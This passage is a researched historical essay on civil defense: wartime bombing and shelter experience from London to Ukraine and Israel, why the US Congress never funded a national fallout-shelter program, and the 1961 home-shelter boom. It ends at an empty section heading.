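The calm also depended on circumstances. Jordan (1966), in *U.S. Civil Defense Before 1950*, compares it with the panics in London in 1917 and Barcelona in 1938, which had helped to convince planners that civilians would break. In both cities, people were exhausted by a long war and could see that their own side had no effective defense against the bombers. British morale fell again in 1944, when German flying bombs and rockets arrived after years of war. Titmuss adds that people coped better because they knew they could go to a shelter or leave the city if the strain became too great. If he is right, some of the empty shelter places also helped people cope, though nobody has measured how much.

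Officials prepared for corpses and hysteria but largely overlooked homelessness. The bombs drove 35 people out of their homes for every civilian they killed. By June 1941 about 2.25 million people had lost their homes, at least temporarily, and the scale surprised the authorities. A ton of bombs killed fewer people than expected but damaged more houses. Israel has had a similar problem recently. *A Year and a Half of Displacement* (the news site Zman Yisrael, November 2026) reported that thousands of families whose homes Iranian missiles had destroyed were in temporary housing or waiting for long rebuilding projects.

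### Gas masks for attacks that never came

The British government distributed about 40 million gas masks before the war, according to British Online Archives' *Civil Defence is Common Sense*. Germany never dropped gas on Britain. Anderson had already told Parliament in December 1938 that if the risk of gas attack seemed lower, the thoroughness of the precautions might be the reason, as the United Press Association's *Air Raid Shelters* reported.

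Britain's gas masks may have helped deter Germany from using gas, since an attacker has less to gain from gassing people who have masks. But Britain also had gas of its own, and Churchill publicly threatened in 1942 to use it if Germany used gas first. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against people who mostly had neither masks nor the means to retaliate. These cases fit both explanations equally well, so we can't tell from them how much the masks mattered apart from the threat of retaliation.

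Anderson also said in the same statement that preparations against gas were ahead of the other air raid precautions. Britain was therefore best prepared for a kind of attack that never came, and less than two years later high explosives began to make hundreds of thousands of people homeless.

### Germany and the Hamburg firestorm

German civil defense was well trained at street level but badly led. Jordan describes how Göring, Himmler, Speer and Goebbels competed to control it, which prevented careful planning. From 1940 Germany built large concrete bunkers in its major cities, many of them towers above ground. These had room for only a minority of residents, and most people relied on cellars.

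On the night of 27 July 1943, British bombers started thousands of fires in the crowded eastern districts of Hamburg during hot, dry weather. The fires merged into a firestorm, in which rising hot air draws in winds that feed the flames and can knock people down. Cellars had protected people well against blast, but now carbon monoxide seeped in and the brickwork heated up. Many people who followed the normal advice to stay put died there, many without any visible injury, while those who ran early often survived. Concrete bunkers in the same districts mostly kept their occupants alive because they had thick walls and doors that shut out the smoke. The Hamburg raids of that summer killed roughly 40,000 people.

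People sheltering in a burning city may also need rescuers to get them out. Hans Rumpf, a general in the German civil defense organization, reported that rescue services in Hamburg saved 6,200 people trapped in shelters, and that firefighters rescued another 18,000. Jordan, who cites these figures, suspects that Rumpf exaggerated his own service's achievements, but that his claims had a basis in truth. Even if rescuers saved only half as many people from shelters as Rumpf reported, several thousand people in Hamburg needed both a shelter and a rescue party to survive.

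The Secretary of War established the US Strategic Bombing Survey in 1944 to study the effects of the air war. The Survey estimated that bombing killed at least 305,000 German civilians and left 7.5 million homeless, or about 25 homeless people for each death, which is not far from the British ratio. It also found that German morale declined under the bombing, but people kept working as long as their factories could run.

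Jordan concludes from the war that even a poor civil defense organization is much better than none, and he uses Japan as his example. A 1948 American military study, known as the Bull Report, called Japanese civil defense "puerile and inadequate" because local groups followed central plans without much initiative. But it also found that very crude shelters had significantly limited casualties and that the evacuation of children had worked well. The study credited the Japanese with confining fires to the areas bombed, although one raid on Tokyo in March 1945 still burned about 100,000 people to death.

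### Warning time and the missile attacks on Israel

People need warning to reach a blast shelter. The German rockets of 1944 gave none because they flew faster than sound, while people could hear the slower flying bombs coming. In *A comparison of the expected number of casualties per bomb* (1944), the Ministry of Home Security used a survey of shelters in the London borough of Wandsworth and concluded that a rocket caused one and a half to two times as many casualties as a flying bomb. The two weapons carried warheads of similar size, so the lack of warning probably explains much of the difference, although rockets also hit the ground much faster.

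Israel has tried to nearly eliminate the journey to the shelter. After Iraq fired missiles at Israeli cities in 1991, Israel required every new home to have a protected room with reinforced concrete walls and a steel door. Sirens typically give people in central Israel about 90 seconds to take cover, and phone alerts usually come several minutes before the sirens when the missiles are from Iran. Switzerland and some Nordic countries have also required shelters in new buildings, but no attack has tested them.

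Iranian attacks tested the Israeli rooms in a 12-day war in June 2025, and again after Israel and the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 (Blanchet, Barakat and colleagues, 2026, *Iran's humanitarian crisis*). In the 2025 war, Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles, which killed about 30 people in Israel. When Iran resumed fire in June 2026 with around 20 missiles, millions of Israelis went back to their shelters and the ambulance service reported few casualties (Benson, 2026, *Israeli home front returns to emergency footing*).

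These tolls are very low for missiles with such large warheads, but shelters don't fully explain them, because Israeli interceptors shot down most of the missiles before they landed. A proper test would compare people inside and outside protected rooms at similar distances from the missiles that got through. A direct hit can still kill people inside a protected room, as one did in the city of Petah Tikva in June 2025.

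The bigger weakness is that many people have no such room. The law covers new construction, so protection spreads only as fast as Israel replaces or extends its buildings. The Jerusalem Post's *When sirens sound, millions of Israelis still have nowhere safe to go* reports that safe rooms save lives but that millions lack adequate protection. *Four Houses Damaged in a Place With One Portable Shelter for 40 Families* (Blumhof and Lukash, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the blast from an Iranian missile damaged four houses near the West Bank settlement of Itamar, in a place where 40 families shared one portable shelter. In ynet's *Another Campaign? We Are at a Loss* (2026), a woman from Dimona who lost her home said that her family's replacement housing did not help her disabled husband, who cannot run to a shelter.

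### Warning and alert fatigue in Ukraine

The best measurement so far of what people do when a warning sounds comes from Ukraine. After Russia invaded in February 2022, the government helped develop a phone app that announces the start and end of each air alert. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) studied more than 3,000 alerts between March and September 2022, using location data from 17 million mobile devices. They compared how far devices moved in the ten minutes before each alert and the half hour after it. Movement was steady before the alert and jumped after it, so the alert very probably caused the jump.

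Van Dijcke and colleagues linked this movement to reports of civilian harm and estimate that the public's response to alerts prevented 35 to 45 percent of the casualties that would otherwise have occurred. The estimate depends on a model because the phone data track people's movements, but not who would have died if they had stayed. It also combines the effect of the warning with that of whatever cover people found, so it is weak evidence of how well any particular kind of shelter worked.

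The response weakened within months. It was weakest in places that had recently spent the longest time under alert, which suggests that people had become tired of alarms. False alarms could not account for the decline. Phones' altitude readings dropped after alerts in the spring but hardly did by late summer, which suggests that people had not switched to sheltering underground nearby. Devices that were away from home during an alert showed the same decline, which is evidence against the explanation that people were staying indoors behind two walls, as the government advised. Van Dijcke and colleagues calculate that 8 to 15 percent of the casualties in the later months would not have happened if people had kept responding as they did at first.

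Londoners had behaved in much the same way. The alert sounded there 1,224 times during the war, and by April 1941 a survey in two boroughs found that people took very little notice of a siren unless they could also hear bombs or guns. This is a serious problem for any protection that requires people to act on every warning, because those who ignore one are usually right that nothing will hit them.

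Better messages might help a little. On days when the Ukrainian government sent special nationwide warnings as well as the usual alerts, the response was nearly twice as large, although people may have been more frightened on those days anyway. In a survey experiment, 2,006 Ukrainians rated evacuation messages as much more effective when they included a clear plan for getting out, but the wording made little difference. FREE Network's *Saving Lives During War* (2025) concludes that people in a war already know about the danger and need practical information on how to escape it.

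Some people who did respond to warnings still found no protection. In June 2023, three people died outside a clinic in Kyiv because they could not get into its shelter during a missile attack. Inspectors then found many other shelters locked or unfit for use, although a national count of shelter places would have included them all.

### Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the single overwhelming attack

The atomic bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people within four months, according to *Radiation emergency preparedness in the middle east* (2026). Hardly anyone was in a shelter. In Hiroshima the all-clear had sounded about 45 minutes before the explosion, and people were on their way to work. Nagasaki's hillside tunnels had room for about 30 percent of the population. Observers spotted the American bombers nine minutes before the explosion, but the city did not sound the raid alarm until afterwards,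 and only about 400 people were in the tunnels.

Most of those 400 lived. The Strategic Bombing Survey reported in 1946 that people well inside the tunnels survived even when they were almost directly below the explosion, and it concluded that shelters could protect those who reached them against anything except a direct hit. This is the only direct evidence of how purpose-built shelters perform in a nuclear attack, and the shelters performed well. But it comes from a few hundred people and a bomb far less powerful than later ones. The bomb also produced little local fallout because it exploded high in the air, so Nagasaki did not test the long stays in fallout shelters that American planners later counted on.

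The cities that coped with bombing had other advantages that a large nuclear attack would remove. A family bombed out in London could sleep in a school a mile away, and rescue parties could come from the next borough. The services improved with practice over many raids. In Hiroshima, by contrast, the bomb killed or injured more than 90 percent of the doctors in one morning. The total of about 71,000 tons of bombs that Germany dropped on Britain over more than five years had less than a tenth of the power of a one-megaton warhead.

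The International Committee of the Red Cross has declared that no credible humanitarian response to a nuclear detonation is possible. That judgement is about help arriving afterwards, so it is consistent with the Nagasaki tunnels having protected people without any help. Together, they suggest that shelters could save people from the explosion without saving them from what followed.

The British government had more experience of civil defense under attack than almost any other, but it found the hydrogen bomb very difficult to plan for. *A Threat of the Utmost Gravity to our Survival as a Nation* (Hall, 2026) describes how the bomb forced the government to plan for a different kind of war in 1954 and 1955. In July 1954 the home secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, told Parliament that the government had not yet decided whether shelters against atomic and hydrogen bombs were worth building (*Britain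 Undecided On Use Of A-Bomb Shelters*). The United States had even less experience to draw on. *Our Missing Shield* (Yoshpe, 1981), a history written for FEMA, lists the failure to learn early from Britain, Germany and Japan among the reasons American civil defense was still only marginal after three decades.

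## Why the United States never paid for a full shelter program

By official estimates, fallout shelters for the whole country would have cost less than one year's defense budget and saved tens of millions of lives in a nuclear war, but Congress never paid for them. It came closest in the early 1960s, when crises over Berlin and Cuba frightened its members. Even then, it paid only to find and stock shelter space in existing buildings.

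The table shows presidents' funding requests and the amounts Congress approved for selected fiscal years, in millions of dollars unadjusted for inflation. The figures come from Yoshpe and, for the 1980s, from Blanchard's *American Civil Defense 1945-1984* (1985).

| Fiscal year | President | Requested | Granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Truman | 403.0 | 31.8 | 8% |
| 1952 | Truman | 535.0 | 75.3 | 14% |
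| 1953 | Truman | 600.0 | 43.0 | 7% |
| 1962 (Berlin crisis request) | Kennedy | 207.6 | 207.6 | 100% |
| 1963 (main request) | Kennedy | 695.0 | 113.0 | 16% |
| 1964 | Kennedy | 346.9 | 111.6 | 32% |
| 1965 | Johnson | 358.0 | 105.2 | 29% |
| 1969 | Johnson | 77.3 | 60.5 | 78% |
| 1977 | Ford | 76.0 | 87.5 | 115% |
| 1983 | Reagan | 252.0 | 147.8 | 59% |
| 1984 | Reagan | 253.0 | 169.0 | 67% |

The share granted rose in the late 1960s mainly because presidents had stopped asking for much.

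### The first requests

President Truman created the Federal Civil Defense Administration (FCDA) in December 1950. China had just entered the Korean War, and some people in Washington feared a Soviet attack on the United States. In March 1951 the new agency asked Congress for $403 million, including $250 million for shelters, as the first installment of a program that would cost about $3 billion. The FCDA planned to find buildings that could already serve as shelters, strengthen others, and then build new shelters in target cities that still had too few. Congress gave the agency $31.75 million, none of it for the shelter program.

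The timing was bad, since by March the front in Korea was stabilizing and the fear of a wider war had eased. Clarence Cannon and Albert Thomas, two senior members of the House Appropriations Committee, also disagreed with the agency about its job. Congress had just passed a law that made civil defense mainly a responsibility of states and cities, so Cannon and Thomas concluded that the federal agency should train people and give advice, and leave "expensive things" like shelters and medical stockpiles alone.

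The agency also argued its case badly. When the committee asked how the agency had arrived at $250 million, an official replied that the job was enormous and this seemed a good start. According to Blanchard, none of the agency's witnesses could say exactly what the money would buy or how many lives it might save.

Millard Caldwell, the FCDA's director and a former governor, then did lasting damage by saying that a comprehensive civil defense system would cost $300 billion, roughly a year's output of the American economy. He had made the figure up on the spot, and it was for deep blast shelters for the entire population, which the agency had no intention of building. In the debates that followed, members of Congress treated it as the price of a merely adequate system. By that standard, $250 million would buy less than a thousandth of what the country needed, so spending it seemed pointless.

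This argument depends on incomplete protection being worthless, which later official calculations for fallout shelters contradict. But Congress could not have seen this in 1951, because the FCDA had not estimated how many lives each level of spending would save.

The FCDA asked for the same $250 million for shelters in each of the next two years and justified the request hardly any better. Over the three years, Congress granted about a tenth of the agency's total requests. Truman publicly called this "penny-wise and pound-foolish", but he had higher priorities and never pushed Congress hard for the money.

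A slip of the tongue may have contributed to the second cut. Yoshpe recounts that the Air Force secretary, Thomas Finletter, told senators in August 1951 that the country was reasonably safe from attack, when he meant invasion. He corrected himself at a hearing two weeks later, where the deputy defense secretary said that shooting down a third of the enemy's bombers would be a good result for air defenses. Caldwell told the senators to support civil defense if it was necessary and abandon it if not. Congress did neither, and Caldwell resigned in November 1952.

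### Eisenhower's refusal

President Eisenhower agreed with the appropriations committees that civil defense was mostly the states' responsibility. His first civil defense director, Val Peterson, dropped the shelter plans in favor of evacuating cities, which was much cheaper. The American hydrogen bomb test of March 1954 spread fallout over thousands of square miles and showed that evacuees would need shelter too. One plan was to dig trenches along the highways and cover them with tarpaper.

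In the House, the Appropriations Committee accused Peterson of trying to do too much, while Chet Holifield, who chaired a subcommittee that investigated civil defense at length, wanted a national shelter system and accused him of doing too little. By Eisenhower's second term, Holifield had introduced a bill for such a system, and the FCDA had reversed its position and proposed its own for $32 billion. Eisenhower responded by appointing the Gaither panel, which recommended fallout shelters for $25 billion.

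Eisenhower turned the panel down. Blanchard explains that he wanted a balanced budget and was trying to ease tensions with the Soviet Union, an effort that a huge shelter program might have undone. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, also opposed shelters. The National Park Service's *Civil Defense Through Eisenhower* adds that Eisenhower thought the money would do more good elsewhere in the defense program. He also feared that a national shelter system could lead to a "garrison state", in which military needs overrode civil liberties.

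The Gaither panel had ranked its military recommendations, such as more missiles and better protection for bombers, above shelters. A president who accepted this ranking but wanted to spend less would naturally drop the shelters first. The armed forces did not object, since many officers thought civil defense showed a "Maginot Line" mentality, a reference to the French fortifications that failed to stop Germany in 1940.

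In 1958 the government merged the FCDA into a new Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization, which announced that there would be "no massive federally financed shelter construction program". The office would instead encourage families to build their own shelters and advise them on how to do so.

### Kennedy's insurance argument

President Kennedy made a new case for civil defense in a speech to Congress on May 25, 1961. He conceded that it would not be cheap, would not protect people from the blast of a surprise attack and would not deter the Soviet Union, which only the power to retaliate could do. But he argued that deterrence assumes "rational calculations by rational men", and that war might also start through an irrational decision, a miscalculation or an accident. He described civil defense as insurance for those cases and said the country could never forgive itself for going without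 it if war came.

The insurance argument was more honest than many earlier ones, and officials could use it to answer the objection that the country needed no shelters as long as its missiles deterred an attack. But Congress could not use it to decide how much to spend, since nobody knew the chance of nuclear war. Blanchard points out that officials used the same argument to justify both Kennedy's large program and the far smaller budgets of the 1970s.

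Fear of war during the Berlin crisis that summer settled the matter for a few months. Kennedy asked for $207.6 million, about twice the usual request under Eisenhower, and Congress approved all of it, the first time since the Second World War that it had funded a civil defense request in full. Kennedy moved the work to a new Office of Civil Defense in the Pentagon, led by Steuart Pittman, a Washington lawyer. The office used the money to survey existing buildings, mark the suitable ones as shelters, and stock them with food, water and other supplies.

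By November 1963 the survey had located 110 million shelter spaces, more than twice as many as officials had expected. Of these, 70 million were ready for use and had the building owner's permission, and 14 million of those had supplies. Supplies cost $2.42 per space, so stocking the other 56 million usable spaces would have cost about $136 million, less than Congress had voted in 1961.

The survey succeeded partly because it needed no new law and little construction, so the office could spend a single large appropriation quickly and produce visible results. The rest of Kennedy's plan needed several years of support. For 1963 he asked for $695 million, but $495 million was for new programs that Congress first had to authorize in a separate law. The largest would have paid schools, hospitals and other nonprofit institutions to include public shelters for at least 50 people in their buildings.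 Committees in both houses delayed hearings on the law, so Congress could not fund these programs. It also cut the remaining $200 million to $113 million.

By then the Berlin crisis had passed. Kennedy had also lost some of his enthusiasm, because the public quarrels over private shelters after his Berlin speech had disturbed him. He decided to avoid publicity for civil defense from then on, and members of Congress noticed.

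### The shelter bill of 1963 and 1964

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 revived the plan. People across the country asked their local civil defense directors where to go, and some members of Congress openly regretted the recent cuts. Carl Vinson, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, had blocked hearings on the shelter subsidies but now let the hearings proceed.

The hearings began in May 1963 and became the most thorough examination of civil defense by any congressional committee up to then. Most subcommittee members were skeptical or hostile at first. The chairman, F. Edward Hébert, seemed to enjoy calling witnesses against the bill, H.R. 8200, most of them from peace and religious groups. But over the summer Pittman answered the objections one by one and won the members over. Hébert eventually lobbied his colleagues for the bill, and the House passed it in September.

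The bill only authorized the spending, and Albert Thomas still chaired the subcommittee that would have to provide the money. In October he cut the civil defense request for 1964 from $346.9 million to $87.8 million and barred spending any of it on continuing the survey and stocking. "We're not building any fallout shelters, period," he said. The final figure was $111.6 million.

Thomas had his own reasons. He often repeated what a mayor of Hamburg had told him after the Second World War, that the best place to be when the bombs fell was outdoors. In the firestorm of 1943, being outdoors was safer than sheltering in the city's cellars but more dangerous than sheltering in its concrete bunkers, and outdoors is the worst place to be in fallout. Thomas also thought the country didn't need to stockpile medicine because it already had drugstores on every corner.

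In the Senate, the bill went to a subcommittee led by Henry Jackson. Pittman believed that most of its members supported the bill, but Jackson would not go ahead without a clear sign that President Johnson wanted it. Pittman asked Defense Secretary McNamara to get Johnson to sign a short note of support. A memorandum went to the White House, but Pittman could not find out what happened to it. On March 2, 1964, he telephoned National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy from outside the hearing room. Bundy promised to speak to McNamara and call back, but he never did, and Jackson shelved the bill.

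In his public letter, Jackson gave two main reasons: the government needed to save money, and shelters and missile defense were so closely linked that it made sense to decide on both together. Blanchard, who interviewed Pittman in 1979, reports that Pittman had drafted this explanation himself to spare his staff the news that the president did not support them. The explanation contradicted McNamara, who told reporters on March 4 that a shelter program could stand alone but a missile defense could not.

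Pittman later told Yoshpe that McNamara had never believed in a nationwide program. When Kennedy decided on one in November 1961, McNamara had argued for stopping at the survey, marking and stocking, and Kennedy overruled him. Pittman blamed McNamara for the loss of his bill, so he was not a neutral witness, but McNamara's later budgets fit his account. McNamara kept telling Congress that shelters would save more lives per dollar than any other defense, but he never again asked for the subsidies. McNamara did not want a missile defense, and Blanchard raises the possibility that he insisted on shelters first as a tactic, knowing that Congress would not pay for them.

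### Fifteen years of shrinking budgets

Pittman resigned within days of Jackson's decision, and McNamara moved the Office of Civil Defense down to the Department of the Army. Johnson's requests then fell from $358 million for 1965 to $77.3 million for 1969. McNamara told the House Appropriations Committee in 1966 that it was wiser to put his efforts elsewhere than to keep asking for something he could not get. Congress took the smaller requests as a sign that the administration did not care. The Vietnam War gave both the administration and Congress a reason to save money.

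The program soon began to decline. In 1969 its new director, John Davis, reported that the survey of new buildings was more than a year behind and that the warehouses would run out of shelter supplies by the end of the 1970 fiscal year. The office had developed improved supplies but had not bought any.

President Nixon ordered a review of the shelter program soon after he took office, but he made no decision until more than two years after it was finished. Most of its options would have cost more, and he chose none of them. In May 1972 he replaced the Office of Civil Defense with the Defense Civil Preparedness Agency, which newly emphasized dual use. The budget stayed at about $80 million a year, but more of it went to state and local governments and less to shelters. That same month Nixon signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that limited missile defenses. Blanchard thinks the treaty probably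 decided the matter, because it rested on mutual assured destruction, and paying for shelters in cities would have been hard to reconcile with agreeing to leave those cities open to missiles.

President Ford's budget office then cut the program for the opposite reason, arguing that it now focused too much on natural disasters, which were the states' responsibility. Congress restored some of the money, and for the first time gave the program more than a president had requested. This may have been partly because much of the budget by then supported staff in the members' own states.

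Inflation also reduced what the civil defense budget could buy. Yoshpe puts the budget, in 1977 prices, at $580 million in 1962 and $80 million in 1980. The $100 million that Congress voted for 1980 bought less than the $31.8 million it had voted in 1951.

President Carter declared in 1978 that civil defense should strengthen deterrence, which Kennedy had said it could not do. But Carter's next budget request included essentially no increase for the program, and in 1979 he merged it into the newly created FEMA.

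### Reagan's seven-year plan

In 1982 President Reagan proposed spending $4.2 billion on civil defense over seven years. The plan relied mainly on crisis relocation, and FEMA expected to have three to seven days to move about 145 million people out of danger. For the first year he asked for $252 million and Congress gave $147.8 million. Some opponents called the plan part of a strategy for fighting a nuclear war. The House Appropriations Committee wrote that it wanted more civil defense but did not believe relocation would work.

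For the second year, FEMA presented the program as preparation for all kinds of emergency, from tornadoes to nuclear attack. The chairmen of two House subcommittees replied that only the wording had changed, and Congress gave $169 million of the $253 million requested.

GAO's *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Plan For Revitalizing U.S. Civil Defense* (1984) describes the state of civil defense after twenty years of small budgets. Shelter signs and supplies had decayed and were of little use. Of 3,063 emergency operating centers, from which officials were to direct a response, 2,713 fell short of FEMA's own standards. Auditors visited 11 radio stations that were supposed to keep broadcasting after an attack and found deficiencies at all 11. FEMA had finished fewer than half of the 3,135 basic relocation plans it needed. It had started with places near military bases and left the big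 cities, where relocation could save the most lives, for later.

The auditors took no position on how much Congress should spend, but they found that FEMA was still considering protection for vital industries and their workers, which could more than double the cost of the plan. Members of Congress therefore had some reason to suspect, as their predecessors had in 1951, that the first installment would lead to a much larger bill. But Congress also refused some very cheap items. In 1983 FEMA asked for $1.2 million for shelter ventilation kits and received nothing, although such kits had saved more lives per dollar than anything else in the official calculations of 1971.

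### Whether Congress was right

Blanchard concludes that the main obstacles to civil defense were social and political, not technical. Every government study he examined found that civil defense could save tens of millions of lives in a nuclear war. He blames its absence on presidents who lost interest, a Congress that refused the money and an agency that was often badly led. Blanchard was a civil defense planner at FEMA, which published his monograph, and Yoshpe, who also blames neglect by presidents and Congress, wrote under contract to the same agency. Both document the budget fights carefully, but the studies they rely on mostly left out fires and hunger, so no one had shown that saving that many lives was technically possible.

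Others think the United States was right not to spend the money. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout* (2014) argues that deterrence got the country through the Cold War. It adds that the public, which never showed much interest in shelters, may have judged the situation better than the officials who called it ignorant. The magazine's publisher has a reason to favor this view, since it is an association that supports the Air Force, which operated most of the bombers and missiles behind that deterrent.

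The long peace cannot settle the argument, so it makes more sense to judge each refusal separately. Congress was probably right, though partly by luck, to turn down shelters in 1951. They were meant to protect against bombs like the one dropped on Hiroshima, and hydrogen bombs would soon have overwhelmed many of them. In 1982 Congress had good reason to doubt an evacuation program that needed days of warning and had few finished plans for large cities.

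The 1964 decision is much harder to defend. Fallout shelters did not go out of date in the same way, and the one subcommittee that studied the proposal in depth came to support it after initially opposing it. GAO calculated in 1971 that a similar subsidy would cost $138 for each extra life saved if war came. Assuming, as before, a war risk of 0.1 percent a year and shelters that last 20 years, that is about $7,000 per expected life saved. Even if the official estimates were ten times too optimistic, $70,000 per expected life saved would have been a good price.

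### What voters reward

Politicians may also neglect preparedness because voters give them no credit for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this using data from American counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They divided federal disaster spending in each county into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control, then checked whether the president's party did better where it had spent more. They compared each county with itself over time and removed national swings, so the results don't simply reflect that some counties flood more often or always vote Republican.

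Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.8 percentage points, and each additional vote cost about $27,000 in relief.

Preparedness spending did, however, reduce damage. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent prevented $7.37 of disaster damage within a single four-year election cycle. Counting later cycles raises the total to about $15, assuming that future savings are discounted at 4 percent a year and projects wear out at 6 percent a year. The first-cycle estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about $1.60 to $13, but even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and the next project might prevent less damage if the government has already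 picked the best ones.

The government spent more on what voters rewarded. From 1985 to 2004, it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief spending rose from $5 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 in the three years before the 2004 election. Over the same period, preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person, excluding fire department grants that were mostly for terrorism preparedness.

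Healy and Malhotra found that voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so the delay before benefits arrive does not fully explain their indifference. Voters gave credit for relief that went directly to individuals, but not for collective relief such as clearing debris. The form of the benefit therefore seems to matter at least as much as its timing. A public shelter is a collective benefit that nobody uses unless there is a war, so a president could expect very little credit for building one. However, Healy and Malhotra did not study civil defense, and voters might react differently to a threat they have never experienced.

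Other researchers are more hopeful about voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarizes a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness and could improve their chances of reelection by funding it. Both findings could be right, since people may want the government to prepare and still not notice when it does. During the Berlin and Cuban crises people noticed, and for a few months Congress was willing to act. The survey of existing buildings could use the money within those months, but the subsidy bill was still in committee 17 months after the Cuban crisis began.

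## Why the public doubted civil defense

In the summer of 1963, while the House was considering the shelter subsidy bill, interviewers asked a national sample of 1,434 Americans about civil defense. *Some Public Views on Civil Defense Programs* (Nehnevajsa, Brodie et al., 1964) reports that 90 percent thought it desirable to mark and stock public shelter spaces, but only 2.2 percent had a shelter of their own. Most Americans approved of civil defense as a government task but were much less willing to do it themselves, for several reasons, some better than others.

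### Approval without action

The interviewers asked people whether they and their families had "a fallout shelter that you've set up yourselves". Only 31 said yes. The interviewers asked the rest whether they were "protected in any way", and about a quarter said they were. Three-quarters of that group meant a place in their own house, which might be a reinforced basement or an ordinary one.

Other surveys from the period found the same gap between support and action. *Orientations Toward Community and Private Shelter Systems* (Mast, 1967) reviewed them and found that support for community shelters rose from about 82 percent in April 1960 to 87 percent in January 1966. At least half of respondents preferred a community shelter for themselves, while 30 to 40 percent preferred a private one. But no survey found that more than 3.5 percent of respondents had a home shelter. The Cuban missile crisis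 made one American in three more favorable to civil defense, yet at most 14 percent started or even considered building a shelter. A 1968 survey, summarized in *Public's perception of local civilian defense efforts and facilities*, found that people supported civil defense planning but had not taken the steps expected of them.

People can approve of shelters in an interview without giving anything up, so questions about money are more informative. The 1963 interviewers asked people to guess how much the country spent on civil defense each year "for each man, woman and child", and then how much it ought to spend. The median guess was $4.64, when the true figure was about 60 cents. People typically wanted the country to spend more than they guessed it did, and only 4.4 percent wanted it to spend less than about $200 million a year, which was well above the actual budget.

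These answers probably exaggerate the public's generosity. The choices ran from less than a dollar to more than fifty, so anyone who picked a modest-sounding amount from the middle of the list chose a figure that was far too high. Nehnevajsa and colleagues also warned that a few dollars a head may not seem like much to people who would balk at a billion. Still, the answers give little sign of a public revolt against shelter spending. Congress could probably have passed the subsidy bill without angering voters, few of whom would have noticed.

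### The home-shelter boom of 1961

When Kennedy took office, Americans had built only about 1,500 home shelters, despite several years of government pamphlets and model shelters (Walter Karp, "When Bunkers Last in the Backyard Bloom'd," *American Heritage*, 1980). On July 25, 1961, Kennedy told about 50 million television viewers that the United States might have to fight over Berlin, and promised to tell every citizen how to protect his family. Within days, the Federal Housing Administration offered to insure loans for home shelters. Civil defense officials gave out 22 million copies of a booklet on building one.

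In September *Life* magazine published a letter from Kennedy urging readers to take its special issue on shelters seriously. The issue said that shelters could save 97 out of 100 Americans, but its editors soon backed away from that claim, as Robey (2017) notes in *The Atomic American*. In October Kennedy openly called on families to build shelters. Two years later, the government's own charts projected tens of millions of deaths in a mid-sized attack even with shelters.

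*The Struggle to Sell Survival* (Bishop, 2019) describes how officials left much of the persuading to business. They worked with makers of concrete, steel and lumber on standard shelter designs, which local dealers then sold. The number of approved dealers rose from 51 to 351 between July and December 1961, and thousands of other firms sold shelters without approval. Salesmen presented the shelter as a home improvement that could serve as a hobby room, a darkroom or a den. In Las Vegas, a swimming pool company turned one of its pool designs upside down and sold it as a shelter.

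Families soon found that shelters cost more than the government had suggested. Official publications said a family could build an effective one for $150. The *Buffalo Evening News* checked the $225 estimate for a contractor-built shelter and found that it would cost about $750. Prefabricated shelters averaged around $2,000, or a sixth of the value of the median American house. Willard Libby, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, encouraged people of modest means by announcing that he had built a shelter for $30, but a brush fire then partly destroyed it.

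Fraud added to the public's doubts. The House Committee on Government Operations' *New Civil Defense Program* (1961) opens with a warning about "fly-by-night operators" and advises families to consult local officials before signing a contract. Some salesmen got around this advice by posing as officials. One told Arthur Doolittle of Long Island that the advertised $495 shelter would not protect his family so close to New York City. Doolittle borrowed money through the FHA program and paid $1,250 for a better one, but the company put up the frame, disconnected its telephone and never finished the job. A Dallas woman paid $2,500 for a steel shelter whose roof fell in during the first heavy rain. One civil defense official inspected 30 home shelters and found that 27 did not meet the minimum requirements.

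Honest dealers also struggled to sell shelters. James Cline, who managed a lumber company in Michigan, put a $725 steel shelter on display. More than 2,000 people came to see it in eight weeks, but he sold only one. James Byrne, a plywood dealer in Detroit, spent $20,000 on advertising for the same model. The manufacturer had told him that two men could assemble it in two to four hours, but his workers took ten hours, and filling the walls with sand would have taken another ten. Byrne offered salesmen $100 for each shelter they sold door to door, but they sold none. During the Cuban crisis he drove the display model around on a truck and took $100 off the price, but nobody bought it. He eventually gave it to a family, who had trouble putting it together.

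Byrne's best salesman heard two common excuses, that the family couldn't afford a shelter now and that it would wait to see what happened in Berlin. Waiting was less foolish than officials suggested, since most crises pass, but a family that waited until war was close would have had to find twenty hours of skilled labor quickly. Contractors who sold finished shelters did better than dealers who sold kits, and one contractor in Orlando averaged two sales a day at $2,195 each. This suggests that the work of building a shelter put people off as well as the price.

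By May 1962 the president of a Chicago shelter company was calling the market dead. He estimated that 600 manufacturers had gone out of business, which later accounts reported as 600 bankruptcies. The Federal Trade Commission had tightened its rules on shelter advertising, and some surviving firms in the Midwest began selling their products as tornado shelters.

Nobody knows how many home shelters Americans built. *Consumer Reports* put sales at 200,000 kits in 1961 and 1962, enough for about one household in 270. The 1963 survey implies far more, about 1.2 million, or 2.2 percent of roughly 55 million households. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because even the low end of the survey's margin is around 800,000. More likely, many people counted a stocked corner of the basement as a shelter. The sales figure leaves out families who built with their own concrete blocks, but it probably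 includes some kits that never left the dealer's warehouse. About 200,000 purpose-built shelters therefore seems a reasonable estimate, with perhaps a million households that had made some lesser arrangement. If the official's inspections were at all typical, far fewer shelters would have worked.

### Neighbors at the shelter door

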